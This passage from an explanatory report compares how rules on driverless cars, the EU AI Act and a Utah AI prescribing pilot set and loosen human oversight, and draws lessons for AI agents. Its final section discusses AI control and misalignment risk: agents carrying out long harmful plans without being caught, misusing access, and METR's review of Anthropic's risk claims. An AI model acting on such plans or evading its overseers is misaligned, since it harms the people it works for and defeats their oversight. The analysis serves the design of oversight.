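China has taken a different approach by regulating what the vehicle does when help is unavailable. 凤凰网 reported that a draft standard completed in June 2026 required a vehicle to respond reasonably using its own systems if communications became unstable or remote assistance failed, so manufacturers could not leave the problem to remote staff.

China's safety standard for autonomous driving is now final, and Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the date it takes effect. The standard covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, and applies to vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on test sites and on roads.

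Requiring cars to handle problems without remote support would have helped in Wuhan, where the cars reportedly lost their connection. It would also have helped in San Francisco, because cars that could cross junctions with dead traffic lights without asking for confirmation would not have joined the queue for it.

A reasonable response is hard to define. California calls the minimal risk condition a "low-risk operating condition", and the CPUC accepts that cars sometimes reach it in a traffic lane. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the industry's standard definitions to include a minimum requirement. Level 4 is the category for vehicles that need nobody to take over, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he writes that a car should arguably lose that classification if it waits for help in a live lane where a human driver would not.

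A minimum standard could require any car whose sensors and steering still work to leave the traffic lane before it stops. It would need exceptions for roads with no shoulder, such as some elevated roads. It could also cause some collisions if cars pulled over without enough information to do so safely, so regulators would have to check crash records as well as stoppages.

Smith also wants companies and local officials to plan for lost communications and for more requests than remote workers and retrieval crews can handle. He says emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the companies by dealing with their stopped vehicles.

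### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers software more broadly. It requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

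This duty has not yet taken effect. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the duties that legislators agreed to postpone. Cooley reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

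Article 14 doesn't set a maximum number of systems per person, a response time or an acceptable rate of missed errors. That flexibility suits a law that covers many kinds of software, but a company could appoint an overseer who has no realistic chance of noticing a mistake. Adding known errors to the work, as with remote agents, would show how many of them an overseer catches.

The Act would also leave many agents outside these duties. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that writes ordinary business software usually would not. EU vehicle-approval law covers driverless cars separately.

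### What carries over to AI agents

California's definition of a stoppage event is a useful model for reporting on agents because it specifies the event, its minimum length and how it ended. A developer could report how many tasks stopped until a person answered and how long those tasks waited. But most harmful agent errors don't stop the agent, so the developer would also need to report how many errors people found afterwards and how thoroughly they searched.

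Oversight also needs capacity for surges, because many agents can need help at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each asks a question every eight hours that takes three minutes to answer. That is 125 questions an hour, enough work for a little over six reviewers. If a faulty update makes all 1,000 agents ask at once, eight reviewers need more than six hours to answer them.

Most agents do little harm while they wait for review, unlike a car stopped in a junction, so the company can usually let the queue grow. The greater danger is that reviewers will clear the queue by approving actions they haven't read. In that case, a limit on approvals per reviewer would protect people better than a limit on waiting time. Agents that control something in real time need a faster response or a way to hand over control.

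The Chinese requirement to cope without remote help also has an equivalent in software. An agent may lose its connection to the AI model halfway through a change. Database programmers often group related changes into a "transaction", which the database either completes in full or reverses. If the agent does the same, the database can restore the old records even when the model is unavailable. The surrounding software could hold emails and payments until the whole task is complete.

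### Oversight that loosens with evidence

A medical pilot in Utah shows how oversight can loosen in stages. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the AI issues them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

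The rule of three shows how much a clean record would prove at each stage. The last column gives the chance that an AI with a 1% error rate would reach that number of cases without a mistake.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that an AI with a 1% error rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

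After 100 cases without a mistake, the AI could still be wrong for 3 patients in 100. At that rate, it would make about 12 mistakes among the next 400 patients, and a physician would see each one only after the AI had issued the prescription. This may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible. The same evidence would be far too weak for an AI that prescribed chemotherapy.

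These limits hold only if the physician notices every mistake. If reviewers miss 30% of them, as people did when searching cluttered images for rare items, 100 cases with no detected mistakes are consistent with an error rate of 4.3%. Later cases must also resemble the earlier ones, so the system should return to an earlier stage when it gets a new version of the model or a wider list of drugs.

Checking a sample of cases costs less than checking all of them, but it is slow to find rare problems. Suppose an AI handles 200 cases a week with an error rate of 0.5%, and a physician checks 20 of them. The AI makes about one mistake a week, and the physician takes about ten weeks on average to find the first. Checking the riskiest cases more often would help, if someone can identify them.

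California also regulates driverless cars in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each test stage requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about two hours.

If a company drove 50,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one per 16,700 miles. The IIHS study found that human drivers have a crash serious enough to report about once per 250,000 miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a system matches them would take 750,000 miles without such a crash. Besides mileage, California requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The freeway ban shows that regulators must also be able to withdraw permission, since they discovered some of the cars' weaknesses only after the public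 service had grown.

### Does unreliability limit the danger?

Some of the most serious risks from AI agents would require them to carry out a long plan without being caught. An agent that often fails at long tasks would probably fail at a long harmful one too, and its mistakes might alert people to what it was doing.

METR relied partly on this kind of argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

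The half-life model gives a rough estimate of how much protection this offers. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. If they succeed at such tasks half the time, they would complete a plan that takes 160 hours of human work about 6% of the time. The real chance may be much lower, because agents do worse on real work than on tests, and people may be trying to stop them.

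But the protection weakens as the models improve. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the chance of completing the same plan would rise from 6% to 50% in a little over seven months. Someone could also run many copies. If 20 copies each had an independent 6% chance, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. In practice the copies' failures would be correlated, so the chance would be lower.

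Unreliability also doesn't protect against accidents, and it can cause them. An agent can delete a database with one wrong command, and a robotaxi can drive into a construction zone by mistake. Limited capability helps only against harms that require long, competent work.

Companies may also remove human checks just as this protection weakens. When an agent needs help less often, a company can save money by assigning more agents to each supervisor. That is sensible if ordinary mistakes are the only concern, but if the agent might also misuse its access, the company would be reducing supervision as the agent became more capable of serious harm.

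Evidence that an agent does its work well should therefore count towards less supervision of that work, but wider access should require separate tests. A record of 3,000 correct payments justifies lighter checks on similar payments. It is little evidence of how the agent would behave with control of the company's servers, which it has never had.
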